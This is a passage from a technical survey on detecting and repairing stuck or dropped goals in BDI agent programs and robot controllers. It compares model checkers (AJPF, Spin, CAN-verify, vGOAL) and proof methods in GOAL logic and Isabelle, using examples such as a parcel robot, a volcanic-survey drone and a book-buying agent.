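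The clearest failure came from the household robot, which had to bring butter and bread to a dining table. In the model without doors, Fair-Outcome liveness was unrealizable without the flag. With the flag, it was realizable in all 44 trials, but the auditor found a trap in every resulting strategy. In one strategy, the robot could enter a cycle of three states in which it kept activating its "place item" capability and never moved again. Peak memory use during synthesis did not reveal the traps, since it was within 6% of the peak for the corresponding System-Goal specifications.

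Conner and colleagues also tried adding a guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying any pending capability. The strategy's transitions, including the trap, stayed the same because the new guarantee also stops applying when the assumption is broken.

The flag doesn't always lead to a trap. In the coffee maker and the river puzzle, Fair-Outcome specifications with the flag produced controllers that passed the audit. The results come from a single synthesis tool, which may choose one of several valid strategies. These results are good evidence for auditing the strategy that will run on the robot, but weaker evidence about how often such traps occur elsewhere.

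### Finding the requirements that conflict

If a specification is unrealizable, there is no strategy to audit, so the developer needs to know which requirements conflict. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) developed an early method for finding the conflict in *Unsynthesizable Cores*. They call a robot deadlocked if its safety rules permit no move, and livelocked if it can keep moving forever but can't reach one of its goals without breaking a rule.

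In one example, a robot starts at the left of a hallway and must visit a goal on the right. It must not enter room r5 while it senses a person, and it must keep its camera on. If the sensor always reports a person, the robot can move around the first four rooms forever without reaching the goal. An earlier method would have identified the goal as the problem, but would also have highlighted all the safety rules, including the irrelevant one about the camera.

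Raman and Kress-Gazit look for a core, a subset of the robot's requirements that no controller can satisfy, but that becomes satisfiable if any requirement is removed. The camera rule isn't in the core. One way to find a core is to repeat the realizability check with different requirements removed. The same specification can have several cores of different sizes, and finding the smallest is much harder than finding just one.

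For a parcel robot facing a door that may stay shut, "deliver the parcel" and "use only the front door" would form a core, which would not include "never open a parcel". The developer learns from the core which requirements to reconsider, but not which one to give up. The method also keeps the environment assumptions fixed, so a core won't reveal that the developer forgot to assume that people eventually leave the hallway.

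### Spurious counterexamples

A counterexample is spurious if the real system can't produce it. One common cause is an environment model that is too general. Suppose a caretaker opens the front door at seven every morning, but the model allows the door to stay shut forever. The developer could exclude that run with □◇open, but it is better to model the known fact that the door never stays shut for longer than a night. Unlike □◇open, this is a safety property, so a log that shows the door shut for longer would refute it.

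Coarse abstraction can also cause a false counterexample. Suppose the door always reopens after exactly three steps, and the developer merges the three shut states into s2 to save memory. The arrows between them become the loop s2→s2, so the model contains an endless wait that the real door can't produce. The developer can detect this by replaying the lasso on the detailed model, where the door is open at the fourth step. Splitting s2 back into three states removes the false counterexample.

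Merging states keeps all the original runs and may add others. If the merged states agree on every fact in the requirement, a pass on the smaller model is reliable, but a failure may come from an added run, so it has to be replayed on the original model. Liveness checks are particularly prone to such false alarms because merging states easily creates loops.

Conner and colleagues had a similar problem with an analysis they ran before synthesis, which warns when a controller could force the environment to violate its assumptions. It flagged the household specifications even where the resulting controllers passed the audit. The warning came from an assumption that the robot never carries two items. The analysis left out the robot's own rule against grasping an item while carrying another, so it reached a state that no valid controller would produce. A small change to the assumption removed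 this warning from all seven specifications they retested, and five then had no warnings. The two with traps still had a separate warning about assumptions that the controller could break, so not every warning was spurious.

A run that violates a liveness requirement can also be real and harmless. In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge program a museum robot with the goal `patrol`, which it keeps all night. No plan or sensor ever adds the belief `patrol`, so ◇B patrol fails on every run. The goal is deliberately designed this way, only to keep the robot patrolling until dawn, so the fault would be in the requirement.

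### Version D

On version A, the lasso points to a missing plan, so the developer adds one for the side entrance:

`deliver: not door_open <- hand_over_at_side.`

The result is version D, in which s2→s1 replaces the no-op. Its only runs from s0 are s0, s1, s1, … and s0, s2, s1, s1, …. Both satisfy ◇B d and the other three basic formulas, without any fairness assumption. If the robot could also idle in s2, the developer would need to assume weak fairness for the side entrance. Strong fairness would be unnecessary, because the robot could use that entrance at every step while it waited.

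The result depends on the side entrance always being unlocked and the new action never failing. If the action can fail, the arrow s2→s2 comes back, and an environment that always returns failure would again keep the agent in s2 forever. The developer should also repeat the safety checks, because a side entrance that leads through somebody's flat would satisfy ◇B d but break the rule against entering flats uninvited.

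The four-state model is slightly inaccurate because the front door is always open in s1, though a robot that came in at the side may have left it shut. This doesn't affect ◇B d, since B d holds in s1 either way. But it makes □◇open true on every run of version D, so the model shouldn't be used to answer questions about the door.

### Recovery plans and goal patterns

Adding a plan works when the developer knows what is missing. More general remedies tell the agent what to do when an attempt fails for any reason. In Jason, the simplest is a recovery plan that posts the goal again:

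`-!deliver: true <- !deliver.`

This takes one line, but if the cause of the failure persists, the robot can fail and try again forever. Hübner and colleagues offer plan patterns that give the programmer more control. A preprocessor applies a pattern to ordinary Jason plans, so the language doesn't have to change.

| Pattern | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative goal | Each plan ends with a test that the agent believes the goal | The agent gives up after one failed plan |
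| Backtracking | The agent tries again after a failure | It may choose the same failing plan forever |
| Exclusive backtracking | The agent uses each plan at most once | It drops the goal when no unused plan applies |
| Blind commitment | The agent posts the goal again even when no plan applies | It may do so forever |
| Single-minded commitment | The agent drops the goal, and signals failure, when it believes a given "impossible" condition | The condition may be too broad, or never become true |
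| Relativised commitment | The agent drops the goal, and counts it as a success, when its reason for the goal disappears | The plan that needed the goal continues as if the agent had achieved it |

The relativised pattern suits a robot that is fetching a beer its owner no longer wants. It is risky for a parcel robot, because a robot that mistakenly loses the belief behind its goal records a success, which is harder to notice than a silent drop.

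Blind commitment relies on a last plan with no guard, whose only step is to post the goal again. Hübner and colleagues assume that the interpreter tries plans in program order and that every event has an equal chance of selection. The second assumption is about fairness, but the first matters just as much, because an interpreter that may take any applicable plan could choose the last one every time, even with the door open, and never deliver.

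This pattern can also make the fault harder to find. Each repeated goal is a subgoal of the plan that posted it, so the plan for the new goal goes on top of the stack. Unless the interpreter removes the finished plans underneath, the stack grows with every attempt. States then never repeat, and a model checker can't report a lasso.

### Retrying without repeating

An agent can avoid endless retries by remembering what it has tried. Ferrando and Cardoso use this approach in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, where a monitor stops a plan that is about to break a rule. The agent undoes the plan's steps, then pursues the same goal with a plan it hasn't used yet. In their example, a rover inspecting nuclear waste finds high radiation on its shortest route, returns to its starting point and takes another route. When no untried plan remains, the attempt fails and the agent's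 ordinary failure handling takes over.

An agent can undo a step only if the programmer has supplied a list of opposite actions. Ferrando and Cardoso note that some actions can't be undone. A robot can drive back to its starting point, but it may not be able to recover a parcel it has left with the wrong neighbour.

Excluding failed plans prevents an endless loop, but it may cause the agent to drop an achievable goal. Suppose the robot tries the front door at nine, fails, and excludes that plan for the rest of the delivery. If the door opens at ten, the robot no longer has a plan for using it. The developer could clear the record of failed plans whenever the door changes, but then a door that keeps opening and closing can keep the robot retrying forever.

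### Planning and long-running actions

An agent can search for a new sequence of actions instead of choosing among stored plans. A planner could find the side entrance even if no stored plan uses it, as long as its description of the building includes the entrance. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* proposes an architecture in which a planner replaces a failing action in an existing plan and the agent can learn a new description of what an action does. A model checker may then have to verify the changed program again. The paper includes no implementation or evaluation, so it gives no evidence of how long this would take.

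If the description is wrong, the planner can keep returning the same plan and the agent can keep failing. The proposed architecture marks an action as suspect when it starts to fail and as deprecated after repeated failures. This could stop the loop, but a robot might also deprecate "enter by the front door" after a week of failures that were only bad luck. Learning by trial and error is sometimes dangerous, as with drones, and the proposal recommends a controlled stop in such cases.

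The same architecture gives long-running actions explicit conditions for success, failure and abortion. The agent suspends the goal while the action runs, watches for one of these conditions, and then continues or makes a new plan. This lets it detect a journey that is taking too long, which a guard tested only at the start would miss. But if none of the conditions becomes true, the goal stays suspended forever. A time limit prevents that, though it may stop a slow action that would have succeeded. Conner and colleagues also rely on such limits, since their model assumes that every activated capability eventually reports an outcome.

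### Reporting the drop

When no remedy works, the agent can report that it is giving up. The single-minded pattern supports this because dropping the goal makes the plan above it fail, and a recovery plan for that failure can send a message. In the quadcopter specification of Conner and colleagues, the supervisor may end in `finished` or `failed`. A failed arming attempt ends the mission with a log entry, while a failure in flight leads to a recovery landing. The auditor accepts both end states, so a clean audit shows that the supervisor can always still reach a proper ending, but not that the mission can succeed.

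The main drawback of a reported drop is that somebody else has to take over the job. If the depot automatically reassigns the parcel to the same robot, the robot can go on reporting the delivery impossible and getting the parcel back forever. Each time, the robot satisfies formula (5), which accepts either a delivery or an honest report. To find this loop, the developer has to include the depot in the model and require that some robot, or a person, eventually delivers the parcel or tells the customer that it isn't coming.

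## Tools for agent programs and what they have found

The parcel robot is small enough to draw by hand, with four states, but a real agent program can have hundreds of thousands. A tool has to derive them from the source code before it can look for a lasso. Some tools run the language's own interpreter inside a model checker, which records the states the interpreter reaches. Others skip the interpreter and translate the program into the input language of an existing model checker.

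Running the interpreter means that the model checker checks the code that will control the robot, which Dennis and colleagues consider important when a regulator has to certify the implemented system. But the result applies only to that interpreter. Gwendolen always takes the first applicable plan, so a program might pass because its plans happen to be in a good order, then get stuck under an interpreter that chooses differently. The main risk with a translation is that the translator misrepresents the language, in which case the result is correct for the translated program but may not hold for the original.

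### AJPF: running the interpreter

AJPF combines the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a set of Java classes for building interpreters for BDI languages, with Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java programs. JPF has its own virtual machine, which can save a program's state and return to it later to try a different execution path. To support a new language, a developer uses the Agent Infrastructure Layer to write an interpreter, which took Dennis and colleagues about two weeks for GOAL. They did not prove that their interpreter follows GOAL's definition exactly.

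Suppose a developer wants to check ◇B d on version A of the parcel robot. The developer writes the door as a small Java class with a choice between the door still being open and having just shut when the robot perceives. JPF saves the program's state at this choice and tries one option, such as the shut door. The interpreter runs a full reasoning cycle. AJPF then looks up B d in the agent's data and moves the Büchi automaton for the negated requirement one step. The program's state and the automaton's state form one pair of the product described earlier, so AJPF builds the product as the program runs. The next cycle changes nothing, so it leads back to the same pair and closes the lasso. If the robot had delivered, the automaton would have had no arrow to follow, and JPF would have returned to the saved choice.

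This works only if JPF can recognise a repeated state. Interpreters often contain counters and statistics that change on every cycle, so the toolkit marks these fields for JPF to ignore when it compares states. The toolkit also treats each long stretch of the interpreter's internal work as a single step, to avoid storing states that are irrelevant to the agent.

JPF does not assume a fair scheduler. Each agent runs in its own thread, and JPF explores every order in which the threads could run, including one where a single thread runs forever. In the rescue example, a searching robot with nothing left to do could loop forever while the lifting robot never got a turn to read its message. Any requirement that the lifting robot eventually does something would then fail, although neither program is at fault.

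Gwendolen's sleep flag prevents this, because once an agent goes to sleep, JPF has to run another one. Dennis and colleagues advise adding a sleep rule to languages that don't have one. They also gave Gwendolen a step written `*b`, which suspends an intention until the agent believes b. Sleeping works like a fairness assumption, but only for idle agents. An agent that always has something to do never sleeps, so JPF still explores the run in which the other agents never get a turn.

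The toolkit's ready-made rules can themselves cause liveness failures. One removes the top row of an intention when no plan applies, which in effect silently drops a perform goal. Another continues to the next step of the plan after an action fails. If that step adds the belief that the parcel has arrived, the robot satisfies ◇B d with the parcel still on board. Dennis and colleagues expect most languages to handle failed actions more carefully, and the toolkit has alternative rules that turn the failure into a problem goal. A developer who uses AJPF should know which rules the interpreter contains, because the same plans can pass or fail depending on those rules.

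### What AJPF has checked

One of the main tests was a contract net, a scheme in which a manager with a goal it can't achieve asks other agents, one after another, whether they can. The manager accepts the first offer. Dennis and colleagues checked several requirements on a version with three agents and one goal, g:

| Requirement | States searched |
|---|---|
| Eventually one of the bidders has the goal g | 79 |
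| Eventually g is true in the environment | 106 |
| Eventually the manager believes g | 152 |
| Whenever the second agent has the goal g, it eventually acts to achieve it | 281 |

On a successful run, the first three requirements come true in the order of the table, and the number of states rises in the same order. This fits the way the product works, since the automaton rejects a run once it has satisfied a simple eventually-requirement, and the search can then abandon that run. The last requirement applies every time the goal appears, so the search has to keep following runs on which the agent has already acted once.

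Dennis and colleagues verified that the manager eventually believes all its goals achieved. This result depends on which agents are in the model. Their published program has two goals, and each has a bidder that can achieve it. If neither bidder could achieve a goal g, both would decline, and the manager would reach its last plan for the request, whose only step is to wait until it believes g. All three agents would eventually go to sleep, leaving the manager in the same position as version A of the parcel robot.

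The auction examples have a similar limitation. Three agents send bids to an auctioneer, and AJPF confirmed that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. But in the published code for the basic auction, the auctioneer's only plan for announcing a winner has a guard that requires a bid from each of the three agents and a bid of exactly 200. If the top bid were 210, or if one agent did not bid, the guard would never hold and nobody would win. The verified property holds for the bids in the model, so a developer would have to vary the bids to find this fault.

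Dennis and colleagues also confirmed the properties described earlier for the searching and lifting robots, although they had to weaken the requirement for the lifting robot. They did not report a liveness fault in an agent program in any of these examples.

In both the contract net and the auctions, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents. Dennis and colleagues describe even their slow examples as having fewer than 500,000 states, which is small for a model checker. Checking them is slow because JPF's virtual machine has to execute many Java instructions to get from one state to the next.

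### AgentSpeak in Spin

Translation avoids most of that work. Bordini and colleagues wrote a translator from AgentSpeak to Promela, the input language of Spin. Promela requires a fixed size for every data structure, so the developer has to set nine limits, including the maximum number of beliefs, waiting events, plan instances in progress and unread messages an agent can have at once. Promela also has no text strings, so the translator replaces each name with a number. It stores beliefs, events and messages in fixed-length queues and turns each plan into a procedure that runs one step at a time.

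If an agent needs more plan instances than the developer's limit allows, Spin stops the verification with an error rather than silently giving a wrong answer. The limit can also expose a recovery plan that retries forever on an ever-growing stack, which a search for lassos would miss. In the Promela model, the stack eventually hits the limit and the search ends, although the developer gets a message about size instead of a counterexample.

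By default, the translated interpreter takes events in order of arrival and runs intentions in rotation, so it doesn't take up a new sensor event before an older goal. The developer can replace both rules. The translator splits the reasoning cycle into four steps that nothing can interrupt: reading a message, revising beliefs, choosing a plan for an event, and running one step of an intention. Spin tries the different orders in which several agents could take these steps, which covers agents that run at different speeds.

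Bordini and colleagues tried the translator on the two cleaning robots mentioned earlier. The collector searches a 5 × 5 grid for two pieces of garbage. It carries each piece to the incinerator and then returns to the square where it found the piece. They checked six requirements:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Whenever the collector believes there is garbage where it stands, there is eventually garbage at the incinerator | fails |
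| Whenever it drops garbage at the incinerator, it eventually wants to go back | holds |
| At some point it intends to take garbage to the incinerator, and then or later it drops some | holds |
| At some point it intends to continue its search and believes it is searching | holds |
| Whenever it wants to continue its search, it eventually moves to the next square | holds |
| It moves to the next square only when it is away from the incinerator and believes it is searching | holds |

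The last requirement is a safety property, and all the others contain "eventually". The one failure came from a mistake in the requirement, as the section on writing requirements explained, so the robots had no liveness fault here.

The third requirement holds partly because the model assumes that the collector's arm never fails to pick up garbage more than twice in a row. The collector keeps trying for as long as it believes the garbage is still there. If the arm kept failing, the collector would stay at the first piece forever and never drop anything at the incinerator. Bordini and colleagues put this limit in the environment model, so it works like a fairness assumption even though it doesn't appear in the formula.

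Bordini and colleagues did find two faults in earlier versions of the collector. In one version, it behaved inconsistently when its search took it past the incinerator, because the program didn't skip that square. In another, the plan for reacting to garbage had no guard, so it started again in the middle of a delivery if the collector passed a dirty square. This is the opposite of the parcel robot's fault, where the guard is too narrow. Bordini and colleagues call both collector faults inconsistent behaviour and don't connect either to a particular requirement, so neither is clearly a case of a neglected or dropped goal.

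### Sixty-five seconds and nine hours

They also translated the same program into Java and checked it with JPF. Dennis and colleagues later rewrote it in Gwendolen and checked it with AJPF. All three checks used the fourth requirement in the table above.

| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated to Promela, in Spin | 333,413 | 66 seconds |
| AgentSpeak translated to Java, in JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes |
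| Gwendolen program, in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

The 2011 paper by Dennis and colleagues reports times of 65 seconds in Spin and 9 hours in AJPF, a gap that later papers often cite. The ratio of about 500 is only a rough guide. Dennis and colleagues took the Spin time from earlier work, which used a different version of the program, and they warn that JPF had changed in the meantime.

Time per state explains the gap better than total time. Spin handled about 5,000 states per second, while AJPF needed about 1.4 seconds for each state. AJPF finished before the Java translation only because it stored a tenth as many states. One likely reason for the smaller number is that AJPF checks requirements once per reasoning cycle and treats much of the work in between as a single step.

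Because the requirement holds, none of the tools could stop early at a counterexample. Checking a faulty program might have taken much less time. But nine hours to confirm one property of two simple robots is a serious obstacle for a developer who wants to find a stuck goal in an afternoon.

### CAN-verify

Xu and colleagues designed CAN-verify for programmers who don't know temporal logic. The tool translates a CAN program into bigraphs, which are graphs that represent both where things are and how they are connected. Rules for rewriting these graphs represent the steps of the CAN interpreter. A second tool applies the rules in every possible way to produce a transition system, and Prism checks whether that system meets the requirements. Since the rules allow any applicable plan, the result doesn't depend on the order in which the programmer wrote the plans.

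Before the search, CAN-verify looks for simple mistakes, such as an event that no plan can handle. This wouldn't help the parcel robot, which has a plan for `deliver` whose guard happens to be false. The search then checks four built-in properties:

1. On every run, the event eventually finishes successfully.
2. On some run, the event eventually finishes successfully.
3. On every run, the event eventually finishes with a failure.
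4. On some run, the event eventually finishes with a failure.

The first is the liveness requirement that a developer usually wants, but the other three help to explain why it fails. Suppose the parcel robot starts in s2, where the door is shut. If the tool counts a goal that the interpreter discards for lack of a plan as a failure, the results would be:

| | 1. All succeed | 2. Some succeed | 3. All fail | 4. Some fail |
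|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (waits) | no | no | no | no |
| Version B (drops the goal) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Version D (side entrance) | yes | yes | no | no |

Four negative answers mean that the event never finishes, which is how a stuck goal appears in this tool. A programmer who looked only for failures would miss the problem in version A, because it waits forever without failing.

The programmer can add requirements about beliefs, written in a fixed form of English. For example, the tool translates "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds" into a formula with the operator AF, which means that every run reaches a state where the belief holds. The tool can also repeat the check for several sets of initial beliefs. This is useful because only the agent's actions change beliefs in the published examples. To represent a door that may be open or shut at the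 start, the programmer would list two initial sets.

The most convincing liveness fault among these tools comes from a drone that studies the aftermath of a volcanic eruption. It has to analyse dust and take photographs, and it starts with its memory and its storage both free. Its main plan runs the two tasks at the same time:

`sensing: true <- dust || photo.`

`dust: ram_free & storage_free <- collect_dust; analyse; send_back.`

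`photo: ram_free & storage_free <- focus_camera; save_shots; zip_shots.`

The action `collect_dust` takes the memory by deleting the belief `ram_free`. Its task releases the memory only in the last action, `send_back`, which requires free storage. In the photo task, `save_shots` takes the storage, and `zip_shots`, which releases it, requires free memory.

Both tasks can start because both guards hold at the beginning. The dust task collects its sample and takes the memory. The photo task focuses the camera, saves its shots and takes the storage. The dust task can still analyse its sample, but it then needs the storage for `send_back`, and the photo task needs the memory for `zip_shots`. Neither task can then continue, and no other action in the program would free either resource. The guards don't prevent this because the agent tests them only when a plan starts.

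Once both plans have started, their six actions can interleave in 20 orders, and only five let both tasks finish. In four of these, the dust task sends its results before the photo task saves any shots. In the fifth, the photo task finishes before the dust task begins to collect. A test would pass every time on a computer that always happened to run the dust task first.

CAN-verify's search for simple mistakes found nothing wrong with this program, but the model checker found that `sensing` doesn't always finish successfully. This violates an eventually-property, and the fault is in the agent program. Xu and colleagues suggest that the programmer might suspect a race between the two tasks and test the idea by replacing `dust || photo` with `dust; photo`. The drone then finishes the dust task before it starts taking photographs, and `sensing` succeeds on every run. However, any delay in the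 dust task now also delays the photographs.

Xu and colleagues took the drone example from earlier work and presented it as a simple illustration. It shows that a tool can find this kind of fault in a program that looks reasonable, but it does not show how often programmers make such mistakes.

Xu and colleagues found no fault in their patrol robot in the two-storey building, whether it started on the first floor or the second. When they added more floors, up to about 20, the time to build the transition system rose exponentially, from a few seconds to a couple of hours. They consider this acceptable for a tool that programmers use at design time, but it would be less acceptable for someone who wanted to try ten small changes in a day.

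### vGOAL

Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, combined the two designs. Their language, vGOAL, extends GOAL with rules for messages and safety requirements. An interpreter builds the transition system by computing what the agents can do, which keeps the model close to the real program. A separate model checker then searches that system faster than the interpreter could.

The translator starts from the agents' initial beliefs and goals. For each agent, the interpreter computes the possible next steps, and the translator combines them into the next states of the whole system. It repeats this until it has covered all possible executions, reusing earlier results when the same beliefs and current goals recur. A state in which no agent has a goal counts as final. The translator writes the result as input for NuSMV, which checks branching-time formulas, or for Storm, which checks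 probabilities. For Storm, it multiplies the probabilities of the actions in each step, then scales the results so that the probabilities of the transitions leaving each state add up to 1.

The test case was a real warehouse system with three mobile robots. They carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station and have to ask for permission before they enter a location. Each robot has a list of deliveries, which it works through in order. Picking up, dropping, charging and moving can all fail, and some failed moves crash the system. Yang and Holvoet ran their experiments on a 2020 MacBook Air. The table gives four of their scenarios, with times in seconds:

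| Deliveries per robot | States | Building the model | Checking in NuSMV | Checking in Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, all from the same station | 1,799 | 90 | 2 | 7 |
| Two, one from each station | 22,572 | 6,320 | 225 | 348 |
| Three, each robot using one station | 22,652 | 6,408 | 220 | 322 |
| Three, each robot using both stations | 45,743 | 25,023 | 1,461 | 2,153 |

From the first row to the last, the number of states grows 25-fold and the building time 277-fold, to about seven hours. Building the model takes far longer than checking it, so a faster model checker would hardly help. The number of states depends on the use of pick-up stations as well as the number of deliveries. With three deliveries per robot, it doubles when each robot has to use both stations.

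The checking times cover a safety property and a property that Yang and Holvoet call liveness, but their liveness property requires only that at least one run reaches a final state. It is a form of EF, so both faulty versions of the parcel robot would satisfy it from s0. Version B would satisfy it even if the door always shut, because s3, where the robot has dropped its goal, also counts as final.

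The formulas used in the two model checkers also differ slightly. The Storm formula requires the successful run to be free of errors throughout. The NuSMV formula allows errors along the way, provided that the system doesn't start in an error state. Yang and Holvoet treat the formulas as equivalent, and they gave the same results in the warehouse. But if a failed pick-up counts as an error, a robot that can succeed only after a failed pick-up would satisfy the NuSMV formula and not the Storm one.

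Yang and Holvoet propose an algorithm for finding errors quickly without building the largest models. It first checks each robot alone. It removes repeated deliveries after the first one from the robot's list, builds a model, and checks the safety requirements and ◇goal for each goal. It then checks all the robots together, with only one goal each. For every possible combination of goals, it checks safety again and checks whether the robots eventually achieve all of them.

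With three robots and two possible deliveries, this gives three models with one robot each and eight with three robots each, about 24,000 states in total. Building them took 24 minutes, compared with seven hours for the full model, and NuSMV checked them in under a minute.

Yang and Holvoet prove that if the algorithm finds an error, the original program is faulty. But the algorithm may not find an error in every faulty program. In the models with three robots, each robot makes a single delivery from its starting position. The robots might block one another only when two of them begin a second delivery near the drop-off station while the third arrives with its first. None of the eleven models would contain that situation.

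As written, ◇goal requires every run to achieve the goal. In the warehouse, a failed move can crash the system before any robot delivers, so this requirement would fail however well the robots' program worked. Yang and Holvoet report the time saved in the warehouse but no errors, which suggests that they used the weaker "some run" property here as well. Their results confirm that the robots can complete the deliveries, but not that they always do, and include no example of a liveness fault that the algorithm caught.

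In *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2025) sped up model building, which had been the slow part. The time the first translator took to build a model grew with the number of goals multiplied by the number of states. The new translator stores more of its earlier results, so its build time grows only with the number of states. It produced the same models as the old one and was faster in all 30 warehouse scenarios, which had one to three robots. The liveness property is still that a path to a final state exists, and the paper reports no faults.

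They also found that the number of states stops growing once the robots' lists are long enough, and they plan to explain this in later work. The number probably stops growing because a vGOAL state contains only the goal each agent is working on, not the rest of its list. A robot on its third delivery can therefore be in the same state as one on its thirtieth.

This keeps the model small, but it causes a problem for stronger liveness requirements. If a list contains more deliveries than the model has states, some state must repeat before the robot reaches the end. The model then has a cycle in which the robot starts new deliveries forever, although the real list is finite. The cycle doesn't affect a check that at least one run succeeds, but a check that every run finishes would report it as a lasso, which would be a spurious counterexample. To remove it, the developer would have to include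 the number of remaining deliveries in the state, and the model would again grow with the length of the list.

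## Proofs, tests and runtime monitors where exhaustive search is out of reach

The largest warehouse model covered only three robots and took seven hours to build. When a program has too many states to search, a developer can try to prove the requirement from the program text. Otherwise, the developer has to test a sample of runs or monitor the agent while it works.

### A logic for GOAL programs

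De Boer and colleagues designed the GOAL language together with a logic for such proofs. Its basic statement is the Hoare triple {φ} b {ψ}, which means that if φ holds and the agent selects the conditional action b, then ψ holds in the next state. If b isn't enabled, the step is a no-op, so ψ must already hold. For the parcel robot, {G d ∧ B door_open} hand_over {B d} is true, but {G d} hand_over {B d} is false because the door may be shut.

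For each action, the developer specifies when the agent can perform it, which beliefs it changes and which it leaves unchanged. The effects on goals mostly follow from blind commitment, which means that after any action other than a drop, the agent either still has a given goal or believes it has been achieved.

The logic builds three temporal properties from these triples:

- **φ unless ψ**: once φ holds, it continues to hold until ψ does, or forever. This is true exactly when every conditional action b satisfies {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}.
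- **φ ensures ψ**: φ unless ψ, and ψ does eventually hold. To prove this, the developer also needs at least one helpful action b, for which {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}.
- **φ leads to ψ**: if φ holds, ψ eventually holds, but φ may stop holding in between. The developer proves this by chaining "ensures" steps and combining cases.

"G d unless B d" is formula (4), which forbids dropping an unachieved goal. "G d leads to B d" gives formula (2), which requires every goal to succeed.

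"Ensures" relies on weak fairness. Suppose φ holds but ψ never does. Then φ ∧ ¬ψ holds forever, by the "unless" part. The helpful action must be enabled all that time, since a no-op could not make ψ true. Weak fairness means the agent eventually selects that action, which makes ψ true and contradicts the assumption.

The advantage over a search is that the developer checks each action once per step of the proof, however many runs the program has.

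### When a guard becomes false for good

In GOAL only the agent's own actions change its beliefs, so to model the parcel robot we have to treat the door shutting as another action. An attempt to prove "G d ensures B d" for version A then fails. Every action preserves the goal or achieves it, so the "unless" part holds, but there is no helpful action because `hand_over` is a no-op in s2.

If we instead start from the stronger condition G d ∧ B door_open, `hand_over` is helpful, but the "unless" part fails because the door can shut before a delivery, making the condition false. Both proofs fail because the guard can become false and stay false.

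For version D, the proof works in two steps:

1. "The robot has the goal and the door is open" ensures "the robot believes it has delivered, or it has the goal and the door is shut".
2. "The robot has the goal and the door is shut" ensures "the robot believes it has delivered".

The door shutting is now an accepted result of the first step, and the side entrance provides the helpful action for the second. Chaining the steps gives "G d leads to B d".

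### The book-buying agent

The worked example of de Boer and colleagues is an agent that has to buy two books online, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Michael Bratman. It has four conditional actions:

- From the user's home page or the cart page, go to the shop's main page, if there is still a book to buy.
- From the main page, search for a book that it has the goal of buying and that isn't in the cart.
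- On a book's page, put the book in the cart, which opens the cart page.
- Pay, if the cart contains a book that it has the goal of buying. This works only on the cart page, and afterwards the agent is back on the main page.

The requirement is that an agent that starts on the home page with an empty cart and the goal of buying both books eventually believes it has bought both. The proof has seven "ensures" steps:

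1. From the home page, the agent reaches the main page.
2. From there, it reaches the page of one of the books. (The proof splits into two similar cases here; suppose it is Dennett's.)
3. Dennett's book is in the cart, and the agent is on the cart page.
4. The agent is on the main page again, and Dennett's book is either in the cart or already bought.
5. It reaches the page of Bratman's book.
6. Bratman's book is in the cart, and the agent is on the cart page.
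7. The agent has bought both books.

At step 4, the agent may pay for the first book at once or go back for the second. The proof can treat both cases together because no action undoes the condition "in the cart and still a goal, or bought".

De Boer and colleagues work out only step 1. On the home page with an empty cart, three of the four actions have no effect. The fourth takes the agent to the main page, leaves the cart empty and keeps both goals, so it is the helpful action.

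They leave the other steps to the reader, and step 7 fails for the program as printed. On the cart page the agent can pay, but the first action also lets it return to the main page, because it still has books to buy. If it returns with both books in the cart, it can't search for either of them. It can't pay, because it isn't on the cart page, and the first action doesn't work from the main page. No action is enabled, so the agent keeps its goal and does nothing forever, just like version A.

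Neither weak nor strong fairness excludes this run, because payment is never enabled again.

A small repair is to let the agent go to the main page only for a book that isn't yet in the cart. Payment is then the only enabled action once both books are there, and step 7 holds. Anyone who checked the triples for step 7 would find the fault, since returning to the main page violates the "unless" part, but a proof on paper can be written without checking them.

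### Checking the proof by machine

A proof assistant accepts a theorem only after checking every step of its proof. In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), Jensen rebuilt GOAL's logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, in about 2,400 lines. He proved that the rules for deriving triples are sound, meaning they never yield a false triple, and that the triples establish "unless" and "ensures" as described above. He also proved that if "φ leads to ψ" holds, then ψ eventually holds whenever φ does.

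De Boer and colleagues state that a goal φ persists, or is believed achieved, after every action except `drop(φ)`. Read literally, the rule also applies to `drop(true)`, which removes every goal, so a proof could miss a silent drop by concluding that the parcel robot still had its goal after deleting it. Jensen instead restricts the rule to actions that aren't drops.

A developer's own triples can also contradict one another, and then no real action could satisfy them all. Jensen therefore requires a proof that the triples are consistent, and shows that if they are, some way of updating the agent's beliefs satisfies them all.

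Jensen's example is an agent that fetches a block. It starts in a drop zone, goes to a room, walks up to a block, picks it up, returns and puts it down. Jensen proved that an agent that starts empty-handed with the goal of collecting a block eventually believes it has collected one. The proof has five steps, one for each action, and only one action is useful in any state. Even so, the example took around 1,100 lines. Jensen describes such proofs as tedious and wants more automation.

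The framework covers a single agent and has no variables, so a second block would need its own set of statements. It also assumes that only the agent changes its beliefs and goals. If somebody else removed the block, that would have to be modelled as an action of the agent, like the shutting door above. Jensen based the example on a real GOAL program but simplified it considerably, and he didn't formalise the translation from program code to logic. The theorem therefore applies to the specification, and the program could still differ from it.

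### The rule for interleaving plans

De Boer and colleagues point out that a proof in their logic holds for any weakly fair scheduler, so the developer can choose a scheduler for speed. This works because each GOAL action is a single step. When plans have several steps, an agent may begin one plan before finishing another, and the order of the steps can matter. The drone in the previous section always finished both tasks when it ran them one after the other, but could get stuck when it interleaved them.

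Alechina, Dastani and colleagues studied this in SimpleAPL, a small language with beliefs, goals and plans. They found that whether an agent reaches its goal can depend on the interpreter's rule for interleaving plans, even if the program stays the same. A proof about such an agent therefore has to assume a particular rule, and it no longer applies if that rule changes.

### How many paths a tester would have to cover

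Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, show that a test suite can cover little of an agent's behaviour, although testing requires neither a proof nor a model of every state. They count the paths through a BDI program, where a path is a sequence of actions that each succeed or fail. Their agents use the most common form of failure handling in BDI systems, in which an agent whose plan fails tries another applicable plan for the same goal, and the goal fails only when no untried plan is left.

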